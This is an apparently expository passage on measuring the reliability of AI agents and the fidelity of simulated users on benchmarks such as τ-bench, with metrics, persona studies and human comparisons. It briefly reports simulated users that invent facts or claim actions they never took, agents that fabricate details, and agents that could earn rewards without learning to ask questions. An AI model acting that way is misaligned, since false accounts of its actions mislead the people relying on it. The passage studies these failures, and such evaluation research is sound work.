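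Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across runs, agents tended to use the same types of action but in a different order. Most handled faults and changed data formats well, but several did worse when the request was reworded.

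Calibration clearly improved, meaning that agents' average confidence is now closer to their success rate. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where agents were still poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. The newest models broke rules less often, and the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

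Rabanser and colleagues give a good reason to measure consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can behave very differently, as the specialist and the generalist do.

However, their overall score depends more on accuracy than they suggest. An agent that always states full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On Princeton's leaderboard, the Brier score ranges from 0.41 for the least accurate agent to 0.87 for the most accurate. Some of the gain in reliability on τ-bench may therefore be a gain in accuracy. The individual metrics are more informative than the overall score, although 26 tasks is a small sample for any of them. The newest model in the study is from May 2026, so later models may do better.

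### When easy questions must be right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the strongest current models for consistency. This benchmark from Google has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

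The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. The main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most of this drop comes from combining four questions, and little from repetition. When the five models only had to answer the same question correctly four times, they averaged 95.5%, compared with 96.9% on a single try. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions was 93.8%. If four questions of that difficulty were unrelated, its expected score for getting all four right would be 0.938⁴, or 77%, which is close to its family score of 80.5%. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a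 model got wrong every time.

A strict measure can reveal differences that an average hides. With less reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score fell by 3 points, from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its family pass^4 fell by 18 points. These figures don't apply directly to customer service, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had previously got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in interpreting images. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

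### Choosing a measure for a use

For a coding agent, pass@k can be the right measure. A developer can generate five patches, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. The failed attempts waste only time and computing power. But pass@k is only achievable with a check that recognizes a correct result. If an LLM judge chooses the patch and sometimes picks a wrong one over a correct one, the user's success rate is lower than pass@k. The share of airline tasks that Chong and colleagues' agents solved at least once in 20 attempts also overstates what a customer would get, since a customer cannot pick the best of 20 conversations.

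A customer service agent usually gets one attempt, because its actions change the customer's account. After Yusuf Rossi's keyboard exchange, for example, a second run could not have started from the original order. This makes pass^k the more suitable measure here. If each customer makes one request, the share who get bad service is 1 − pass^1, not 1 − pass^k, and it is a quarter for both the specialist and the generalist. pass^k adds information about how those failures are spread across requests. A company can give the specialist the half of requests it always handles and send the rest to staff. It can't divide requests this way for the generalist, which may fail on any of them, so two customers with identical refund claims may get different answers.

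A wrong answer key also lowers pass^k, because correct solutions are marked as failures on every run. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks for this reason.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure, an agent would need a 99.99% success rate on each run. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test runs without a failure, far more than any τ-bench domain provides in normal use.

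Even that result would hold only under the test conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that anyone claiming reliability must state what counts as a failure and under which operating conditions the claim applies. If the company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to retest the affected parts.

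## Separating the kind of user from the task

An agent's performance also depends on the user. Mei Davis, the τ-bench shopper who can either return a bottle or exchange two other items, says very little, and the agent has to compare how much each option would save her. If an agent often fails her task, it may be because of the arithmetic or her brevity. We can't tell which from the score, because τ-bench always pairs her persona with the same request.

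User-aware evaluation separates the kind of user from the task by holding the task fixed and varying only the persona. A terse and a talkative version of Davis would want the same refund, and the starting database and grader would also be the same. If an agent scored 20 points lower with one version than with the other, the difficulty of the task could not explain the difference. Averaging these differences across all tasks gives the effect of the persona.

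Chong and colleagues argue for this kind of evaluation and give the example of an employee who needs a flight from New York to Singapore. Fares above $5,000 require a manager's approval. An expert user asks for the cheapest flight upfront, but a less experienced one gives only the dates. A good agent then asks whether to book the cheapest option, which costs less than $5,000. A poor agent proposes a $6,000 flight, the user agrees, and the booking goes to the manager unnecessarily. A test with only expert users might never reveal the difference between the two agents.

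### One persona for every task

Chong and colleagues write the simulated user's prompt as

u = f(p, i)

where p is the persona, i is the task instruction and f is a template that joins them. They wrote two personas, an expert and a non-expert. Neither mentions flights, shops or phones, so the same two texts work for every task.

The expert understands the system and gives complete, precise answers, but shares only what the current step needs. The non-expert is "clueless" and casual, answers only what the agent has just asked, and must always leave out some key context.

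The template f adds general rules that forbid the user to add or skip requests, or to mistake an agent's suggestion for something the agent has already done. It also has the model write each message in two steps. First, the model writes a private reflection on its role, the stage of the conversation and the agent's last reply. It then receives this reflection in a second query and writes the message. Chong and colleagues do not compare this user with one that skips the reflection, so it is unclear how much the extra step helps.

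The separation isn't complete, because some of τ²-bench's task instructions also include persona details. One airline customer, who wants to downgrade all his business-class flights, is described in the instruction as "emotional and a bit angry", so he is angry both as an expert and as a non-expert. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two, but both versions have a trait that their personas don't specify.

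Developer tools now use the same split. Google's *User Simulation* describes an agent toolkit in which a developer writes a conversation plan for what the user must get done and separately picks a persona, such as "NOVICE", that determines how the user phrases things and reacts. *PersonaEval* (2026) describes a system that also keeps the persona and the application under test technically isolated from each other.

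### Measuring how quickly an agent makes progress

A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. An agent usually needs more turns to help someone who holds back information, but a success rate doesn't reflect this. Chong and colleagues therefore have the LLM judge calculate progress, the share of grading notes met, after every turn. They write progress after turn t as p(t) and derive two measures from it.

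The first is the area under the progress curve (AUC), which is unrelated to the AUROC used for judges. The paper defines it as an integral over the whole conversation but doesn't say how to scale it. The scaling is in SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.auc*, which places the first turn at 0 and the last permitted turn at 1, and connects the progress values with straight lines. If a conversation ends early, its final progress counts for the remaining turns. With a limit of M turns, this gives

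AUC = [p(1)/2 + p(2) + … + p(M − 1) + p(M)/2] / (M − 1)

The second measure, progress per turn (PPT), is the final progress divided by the number of turns the agent needed to reach it.

Suppose a task has four grading notes and a limit of eight turns. A quick agent meets two notes in each of the first two turns, and a steady agent meets one note in each of the first four turns. Both end with a progress of 1.

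| Agent | Progress after turns 1 to 4 | AUC | PPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | (0.25 + 6 + 0.5)/7 = 0.96 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Steady | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | (0.125 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 4 + 0.5)/7 = 0.84 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

AUC also depends on when progress happens. An agent that met three notes in the first turn and the last one in the fourth would have the same PPT as the steady agent but an AUC of 0.91. Chong and colleagues recommend AUC for tasks where early progress makes later steps easier, such as a web search, and PPT for tasks where order doesn't matter, such as booking both a flight and a hotel.

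They mostly report best-of-k versions of these measures. MaxAUC@k, for example, is the highest AUC among k runs of each task, averaged over all tasks. MaxPPT@k and MaxProgressRate@k are computed the same way, so the best AUC and the best PPT for a task may come from different runs.

### Experts and non-experts compared

Chong and colleagues used 21 airline and 25 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with 20 runs each and at most 15 turns per run, and 37 tasks from ToolSandbox, with eight runs each and at most eight turns per run. GPT-4.1 played the user and judged the results. The agents were based on six models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The table shows mean progress over all runs, first with the expert and then with the non-expert.

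| Agent | Airline, easy tasks | Airline, all tasks | Retail | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.77 | not tested | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
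| Mistral Large | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.79 |

Most agents got slightly less done for non-experts. The large gaps in the first column are weak evidence, because the easy set seems to contain only five tasks (the share of them that an agent solved is always a multiple of 0.2). GPT-4.1's drop from 0.95 to 0.82 could come from a single task on which its progress fell by 0.65. On all 21 airline tasks, it dropped by only 0.08.

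The effect on speed was more consistent. MaxAUC@k was lower with the non-expert for every agent on every set of tasks, and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the full airline set. But this largely follows from the prompt, since a user who must withhold details will nearly always need more turns, however good the agent is.

The persona can change which agent looks better, even when the grader stays the same. With the expert, Mistral Nemo solved 86% of the airline tasks at least once and GPT-4o-mini solved 62%. With the non-expert, Mistral Nemo solved 38% and GPT-4o-mini solved 76%. The ranking by mean progress also reverses, so picking the best of 20 runs can't be the whole explanation.

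Mistral Nemo is not generally the better choice for experts. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o-mini made far more progress with both personas. On ToolSandbox, the model that solved more tasks at least once also depends on the persona, but in the opposite direction, with Mistral Nemo ahead for non-experts and behind for experts. Those differences amount to two or three tasks out of 37, and GPT-4o-mini's mean progress was clearly higher with both personas.

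Some agents did better with the non-expert, as GPT-4o-mini did on the airline tasks. Chong and colleagues found conversations in which the expert gave all the details in the first message and the agent started making things up, apparently because it had received too much information at once. The expert persona forbids sharing all the details at once, so the simulated user broke its own rules in these conversations.

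The best-of-k measures also don't show how unreliable some agents were. In retail, Mistral Nemo's best runs reached an average progress of 0.99, but its mean over all runs with the expert was 0.57. Under τ²-bench's own method, GPT-4o solved all 25 retail tasks at least once but only one of them in all 20 runs. The mean is a better measure of how different customers fare.

### Acting first and asking later

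AUC is often higher for an agent that acts first, even though Chong and colleagues assume that a good agent asks when a request is incomplete. In one ToolSandbox task, a non-expert wants to know what an upcoming reminder says. Mistral Nemo searched immediately, found nothing for today or tomorrow, and then found the reminder on a later date. GPT-5 first asked about the time zone, the profile identifier and which reminders the user meant. Both agents finished in the same number of turns and had a PPT of 0.20, but Mistral Nemo's AUC was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61.

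Three of the four grading notes concern looking up the time and then searching the reminders. Mistral Nemo could meet all three in the first turn, even though its search found nothing. That seems reasonable here, because a failed search does no harm and GPT-5 asked for things it didn't need.

Other actions can't be repeated, such as Yusuf Rossi's keyboard exchange, which blocked the exchange of his thermostat. A grading note for the keyboard would have given the agent early credit, and the agent would have kept it, because the software described in SAP's *agent_inspect.metrics.scorer package* never re-examines a note once the agent has met it. With a limit of 15 turns, a question that delays all further progress by one turn lowers AUC by up to 0.07. A careful agent therefore loses AUC with each such question, and can make up the loss only if the question prevents a mistake that the notes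 cover.

PPT has a different flaw. It counts turns only until the agent last makes progress, so getting stuck early can raise the score. In the example with four notes, an agent that met two in the first turn and none afterward would have a PPT of 0.5. That is as high as the quick agent's and twice the steady agent's, although both finished the task.

This seems to have happened in the experiments too. On one airline task with the non-expert, Mistral Nemo had a PPT of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.482, while GPT-4o-mini had a PPT of 0.125 and an AUC of 0.714. SAP's formula gives exactly these values if Mistral Nemo met half the notes by the second turn and then got stuck, and GPT-4o-mini met all of them by the eighth. If so, PPT ranks the agent that failed above the one that succeeded. On the easy airline tasks, Mistral Nemo also had the higher MaxPPT@k with non-experts (0.48 against 0.37) but solved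 fewer tasks. Chong and colleagues attribute this to how the two agents' progress was spread over the turns, but runs that stalled early could produce the same pattern.

### What a persona leaves open

The same persona prompt can produce different kinds of user depending on which model plays it. When Chong and colleagues had GPT-5 play the user instead of GPT-4.1, the gap between personas almost disappeared. The GPT-4.1 agent's MaxAUC@k was 0.85 with the expert and 0.83 with the non-expert, and its mean progress was slightly higher with the non-expert. Chong and colleagues suspect that a more capable model behaves more like an expert even when its prompt asks for a beginner. An effect of expertise measured with one user model may therefore not appear with another.

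Other research also suggests that giving a model a written persona does not ensure that the model will act on it. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests whether models act on a trait in their persona during everyday digital tasks that never mention the trait. Even the leading models passed fully at most 84.7% of the time.

Two personas also represent a company's customers only crudely. The non-expert prompt changes the user's tone, knowledge of the system and willingness to volunteer information at once, so the results can't show which of these matters. Real beginners may instead say too much, misremember an order number or lose patience.

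*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) splits the persona into 23 dimensions that describe who the user is, how the user behaves, or how the user feels as the situation develops. Researchers can vary one dimension while keeping the others fixed. Over 64,698 conversations, the share of goals achieved differed by 15.8 percentage points depending on the persona. *AgentWorld* (2026) scores each user from 0 to 1 on the Big Five personality traits. For example, a user with an agreeableness of 0.1 and a neuroticism of 0.9 is confrontational and easily upset. A very agreeable user may make the task too easy and hide an agent's weaknesses.

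Barres and colleagues took a more specific approach in τ²-bench, with "easy" and "hard" personas for the telecom tasks. Chong and colleagues object that nobody can reuse these prompts in other domains. They are right, but a specific persona can capture difficulties that a generic one misses. For example, someone who gets flustered by phone settings is hard for a telecom agent to help, but may have no trouble returning a water bottle.

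*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of a related group of tests in which simulated users give feedback, reveal preferences or spread a request over several turns. These tests can show whether an agent finds out what a user wants. To learn whether it serves some kinds of users worse than others, researchers also have to give each kind the same task.

### The same computer task for different people

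*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind with recent models, and it tests agents that operate a web browser. It uses 74 tasks from two existing benchmarks. In 38, the agent gathers information from live websites, and in the other 36 it acts on a copy of a real site, for example by ordering food or sending an email. Each task came from five requesters: an expert, an older adult, a young adult, a practical user with a deadline, and a control that passed on the benchmark's original instruction word for word.

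There are 44 personas, one for each group in each of 11 domains. Each has 37 attributes, such as income, patience, eyesight and tolerance for risk, drawn from a much larger list in *MatrAIx* (2026). GPT-5.6-terra played all of them. For each one, it received the persona and the original instruction, wrote an opening request in that person's own words, and answered up to five questions from the agent. The agent saw only this conversation. At the end, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5.

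Task completion is the average share of requirements met, and the results below are means over nine models.

| Who asks | Task completion | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 |
| Practical user | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young adult | 0.414 | 3.42 |
| Older adult | 0.402 | 3.10 |

All nine models did worse with every persona group than with the original instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second with the original instructions and seventh with older adults, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. But each model attempted each request only once, so chance may explain some of these changes.

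Averaged over the four groups, the drop is 0.248, or 36%. Most of it has little to do with the kind of user, because completion falls by 0.185 even with expert users. The original instructions are detailed specifications that may name a website or say which tabs to leave open. The persona prompt tells the model that most people would never phrase a request like that, but the grader still checks for these details and accepts only the named site. The differences between the groups, at most about 0.10, are a better measure of how much the kind of user matters. Even a difference of that size is large, since the best and worst of the nine models differ by only 0.14 with expert users.

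To find out why scores fell, Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than runs with the original instruction for the same task and model. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user asked for but got a requirement wrong. In 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned, which was more common with older adults than with experts. In 2.1%, it ignored something the user had mentioned. The remaining runs ended before the final step, and in more than half of these (11.2% of the total), the user had asked the agent to stop there.

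These requested stops show how hard it is to hold a task fixed. In one run, a simulated older adult wanted to hire someone through a freelancing site but insisted on confirming a fixed price before the agent sent anything. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped. The user gave it 5 out of 5, but the grader failed the run because no offer had been sent. The persona had changed the task as well as the wording, but the answer key had stayed the same. Chong and colleagues' template forbids the user from adding requests, which limits this problem but also excludes cautious customers like this one.

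Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying out what the user said over a long series of actions. The 59.9% figure only partly supports this, because they count a requirement as acted on even if the agent misunderstood it. Vague wording may therefore have caused some of these errors.

Neither of two remedies tried with GPT-6 Astra restored performance. Showing the agent the user's full profile slightly lowered completion on information tasks, and forcing it to ask at least one question before acting resulted in completion of 0.421, compared with 0.434 without that requirement. In the main experiment, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Asking is useful only if the agent asks about the right thing, so a measure that simply rewarded questions would be no better than one that penalizes them.

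When the request was the original instruction, forced questions even lowered completion of the action tasks, from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with wishes that were not in the instruction.

The satisfaction ratings are less trustworthy than the completion scores. Two people rated the results of 22 tasks, and each matched the simulated user's rating exactly only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point in nearly 80% of cases. The simulated users' messages also revealed little of their 37-attribute personas. A judge that read only these messages found just 15.4% of the profile's main dimensions clearly expressed, and accessibility needs hardly ever came up. Li and colleagues warn that personas can encode stereotypes, and that differences between their groups should not be taken as differences between real older and younger people.

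## Whether simulated users follow their instructions

A task instruction or persona affects a test only if the model playing the user acts on it. Instruction fidelity is how well a simulated user follows its task instruction and the general rules in its prompt. It differs from human fidelity, which is how closely the simulated user's behaviour and the results it produces match those of real people. A simulated user that waits for every question, answers it correctly and never loses patience may follow its prompt perfectly without behaving like a real customer.

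The general rules that Barres and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench fit on about a page. They tell the simulated user to treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown, give information and use its mock phone only when the agent asks, and continue until it has reached its goal.

A simulated user can't always follow every rule, because some rules conflict. Yusuf Rossi's instruction says he wants everything settled in one go, but the general τ-bench prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reprints, tells the user not to reveal the whole instruction at once. That may be why the user mentioned the thermostat only after the agent had exchanged the keyboard.

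### How simulated users go off-script

Many simulated users volunteer information. In one telecom run from *UserProxyBench*, the user's first message included "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his phone number, before the agent had asked for either.

Other simulated users invent facts. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline customer whose instruction said he did not remember his reservation number. The user said so at first, but made up several numbers when the agent insisted. In telecom, users also invent the state of their phones. Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, said a picture message had gone through when the last check had shown a failure. In another run, it claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so airplane mode stayed on.

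Some simulated users abandon part of their goal. One of Kim and colleagues' customers had to book a flight and then add a carry-on bag, but never mentioned the bag, even when the agent asked if there was anything else. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a user that accepts a refund in store credit, contrary to its goal.

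Finally, a simulated user may leave out information the agent needs. Some airline instructions give a name without saying that it is also the customer's user ID, and the simulated user doesn't always give it as the ID. That omission is partly due to the instruction.

Kim and colleagues read 50 τ-bench airline conversations with GPT-4o as the user and found that it departed from its instructions in 11 of them, or 22%. An LLM judge missed many of these errors. Barres and colleagues, who had two people read each conversation, found user errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but errors made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the mock phone, which lets the user read the status bar instead of making up what it shows.

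Later counts are lower but measure different things. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which introduced the banking domain, counts only errors that could prevent success and reports them in 4 of 194 runs. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 replies were wrong, or 1.3%. At that rate, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 12% chance of containing an error.

### Grading the user instead of the agent

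Ashish Jain and Armaan Sandhu built *UserProxyBench* to grade simulated users separately from the agent. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven other models each played the user in the same 375 tasks (114 telecom, 114 retail, 97 banking and 50 airline).

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, 2,141 in total. Each criterion concerns only the user and has to quote the passage in the instruction or rules that it is based on. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then applied them to every run without knowing which model had played the user. The fidelity score is the share of runs in which the user met all the criteria that applied:

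fidelity = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Here N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if the user met every criterion in run i and 0 otherwise.

This is a strict measure. The average task has 5.7 criteria, so a simulated user that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score 0.97^5.7, or about 84%. Under the same assumption, the lowest and highest scores in the table correspond to meeting each criterion about 91% and 97% of the time.

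| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | Fidelity | Fidelity in telecom | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 | 5.6 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 | 1.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 18.4 cents |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 | 0.6 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 | 2.5 cents |
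| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 | 1.4 cents |

The choice of user model made the biggest difference in retail, where the agent scored 0.588 with GPT-5.4 mini as the user and 0.886 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A run can succeed even when the simulated user behaves incorrectly. In 24.4% of successful runs, the user broke at least one criterion. In telecom, the agent's reward was 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated user, but Sonnet met all its criteria in only 47% of runs, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 mini.

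Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success rate with and without each kind of violation, separately for every user model and domain, to see which violations matter for the reward. When the user deviated from its goal, which happened 134 times, the success rate was 52 percentage points lower on average. When the user volunteered information, which happened 480 times, the success rate was only 4 points lower on average, and in at least half of the comparisons it was higher.

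Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. Among successful runs, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user volunteered information. An agent that would have forgotten to ask who the customer is can pass if the customer volunteers this information. Some developers also train agents by rewarding successful conversations with simulated users, and an agent trained with users who volunteer information can earn the reward without learning to ask questions. The size of the effect on tool calls and questions is less certain, because runs with and without early disclosure may also differ in other ways, such as the task.

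Fidelity was lowest in telecom for all seven models, whereas Barres and colleagues had found the fewest errors there. This is probably because a mock phone gives the simulated user fewer reasons to invent things but doesn't stop it from talking too much. A single fidelity score combines these two problems. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B would rise from sixth place to third, and Gemma 4 26B would fall from fourth to last.

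Each model played each task only once, so each mean reward has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three could be. The results also all come from a single agent.

The fidelity scores depend heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote and applied the criteria. If it misread an instruction, both the criterion and the verdict could be wrong. One author checked ten tasks in full and 50 other criteria or verdicts, but there was no independent rater.

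In telecom, a program can partly check the judge, because the answer key lists the repairs the user has to make on the phone. The user missed a repair in 54 of 658 runs, but the judge marked every criterion as met in 23 of those. The judge may not have been wrong all 23 times, because the user is allowed to act only when the agent asks, and some of the missed repairs may be the agent's fault. Counting every missed repair against the user would change the telecom scores by 0.01 to 0.07 and leave the ranking the same.

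### Keeping track of the goal

User errors can make a task easier as well as harder. τ²-bench includes a prompt for an LLM judge to classify serious user errors by whether they helped or hindered the agent (*SEATauBench*, 2026).

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call a success "illusory" if the simulated user made any error. They classed 48.1% to 60.6% of successes as illusory across five existing methods of simulating users. Most of the models playing the user were small, which may partly explain why these figures are much higher than the 24.4% in UserProxyBench.

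"Illusory" is too strong a word for some of these successes. In one run, the agent offered the simulated user ten trains. The user was supposed to respond to a long list by asking for departures after 05:28, and only then pick the train that arrived first. Instead, it immediately picked the right train, which left at 05:29. This saved the agent a search, but a real traveller would be unlikely to ask for a new search with the right train already on the list, so following the instruction more closely would have made the user less realistic.

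Zheng and colleagues also use the name ARGUS for their own simulated user, which they designed to make fewer errors. An ordinary simulated user has to work out what it has already achieved while writing its next message. In about 50 conversations with two small models, Mehri and colleagues found that a third of the failures came from forgetting or confusing parts of the goal, such as asking to return two items instead of returning one and exchanging the other. They then gave the model an updated list of its goals before each message, which raised the share of goals and rules it met by up to 5.4 percentage points.

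ARGUS keeps its goals in a stack, a list whose top item is handled first. In Zheng and colleagues' example, GPT-5.1 first converts Rossi's instruction into a profile and a task that contains both exchanges, with a separate rule for what to do if no suitable keyboard has a backlight. At each turn, the model can add an item to the stack, remove a finished one, modify one or leave the stack unchanged. When the agent reports that the backlit keyboard is sold out, the model changes the keyboard request and keeps the thermostat in the stack. A second query then produces the message to the agent.

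On the retail tasks, ARGUS leaked information early or accepted something its instruction ruled out in 21.7% of conversations, compared with 39.3% to 46.6% for the other methods. Across retail and a second benchmark, the share of illusory successes fell to 33.6%.

Much of ARGUS's improvement may come from clearer instructions. Zheng and colleagues combine four kinds of error into an overall score out of 100. With Qwen3-30B as the user, the standard τ²-bench method scored 65.1 in retail and ARGUS scored 85.6. When they gave the standard method the same structured goal and similar rules, but no stack, its score rose to 78.0, closing more than half of the gap.

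The judge is also least reliable on the errors that matter most. Its agreement with people on whether the user broke a constraint was 0.60 on a scale corrected for chance, compared with 0.81 over all types of error. Even the human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.46 on whether the user followed its if-then rules.

ARGUS costs about five times as much per conversation as the standard method with the largest model tested. Zheng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work the same way. It scored 85.8 in retail for about a tenth of a cent per conversation, while the standard method with a 235-billion-parameter model scored 73.1 for about a quarter of a cent.

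Developers can also discard faulty conversations instead of improving the simulated user, as Bogavelli and colleagues do with the help of an LLM judge. Seven reviewers found that the simulated user was faithful to its goal in all 50 conversations they rated. However, if an agent's confusing messages tend to make simulated users depart from their instructions, discarding those conversations hides some of the agent's faults.

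### Controlling what the user may reveal

Disclosure gating addresses early disclosure by setting conditions for when the user may reveal each fact. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), each hidden fact has a list of trigger words, such as "budget" and "price". A language model decides whether the agent's question matches them in meaning, and the user reveals the fact only if it does. The user in *MultiVerse* (2026) has a list of details written for the task, such as the new time of a family dinner. It uses that list to answer direct questions and declines all others. It may also correct a wrong value that the agent mentions.

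Such rules make replies easier to check, but if the gate fails to recognize a reasonable question, the evaluation penalizes the agent for lacking information it correctly asked for. A gate also makes every simulated user withhold information until asked, so it can't test how an agent copes with a customer who says everything at once.

*CompanionBench* (2026) tests agents that offer emotional support. Its simulated user opens up only to an agent that earns its trust, so asking the right question isn't enough. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) specify the mechanism in full in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. The user has three layers of things to disclose: facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five gates control access to them. Accurately naming what the user feels opens the second layer, while judging or lecturing the user moves the conversation back one gate.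 Liu and colleagues used a program with these rules to generate training conversations, then trained a model to follow the rules without the program.

To test how much the gate matters, they trained a second simulated user without the labels that tie each piece of information to a gate. Using this version moved some of the 12 companion agents by up to three places in the ranking, although no agent's score changed detectably. Rerunning the original user once moved agents by at most one place, but the normal variation could be larger than a single rerun shows.

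Replacing the trained user with a prompted GPT-5.1 had the opposite effect, raising the agents' scores by about 0.52 points but changing the ranking by at most two places. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the ranking and the scores whenever the model that plays the user changes. They do not claim that the gate describes how people behave, and human raters could still tell the trained user's messages from real ones more often than chance.

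## Whether simulated users predict results with real people

An agent that completes 80% of a benchmark's tasks may not complete about 80% of the same requests from real customers, because even a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may be easier or harder to serve than a person. To test this, researchers put people in the simulated user's place and keep the agent, the tasks and the grader the same. Two groups did this with τ-bench in 2026.

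### Calibration error

The simplest test is to compare the two overall success rates, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an agent has these results at three levels of difficulty:

| Tasks | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

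Overall, the agent succeeds in 65% of conversations with simulated users and 59.5% of those with people, a gap of only 5.5 points. Calibration error averages the gaps at each level, whatever their direction:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + … + w_M|h_M − s_M|

Here M is the number of levels, hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates at level i with people and with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of conversations with people that are at that level. In the example, the calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 15.5 points.

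With the same weights, the calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap. It is almost never zero, because two sets of conversations differ by chance even if the users are equally easy to serve.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran each task five times, with GPT-4o also simulating the user, and grouped the tasks by number of successful runs, from zero to five. They then picked three tasks from each of the six groups. One of the 18 is a variant of Yusuf Rossi's exchange, which the agent completed in four of its five runs.

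The researchers removed names and personality traits from the task instructions. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in nearly every group. Each participant received four tasks and chatted with the agent. The researchers told participants to behave naturally but not to make up information. τ-bench's own program graded the results.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
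|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 points |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, ages 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, ages 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, ages 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Seshadri and colleagues also ran all 115 retail tasks with four simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of user model can shift a score by 9 points. These rates shouldn't be compared with the 45.2% success rate for US participants, because the 18 tasks behind that figure are harder than average. Those tasks include three from each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate on them is exactly 50%. The gap between US participants and simulated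 users is therefore only about 5 points, and speakers of Standard American English did as well as the simulated users.

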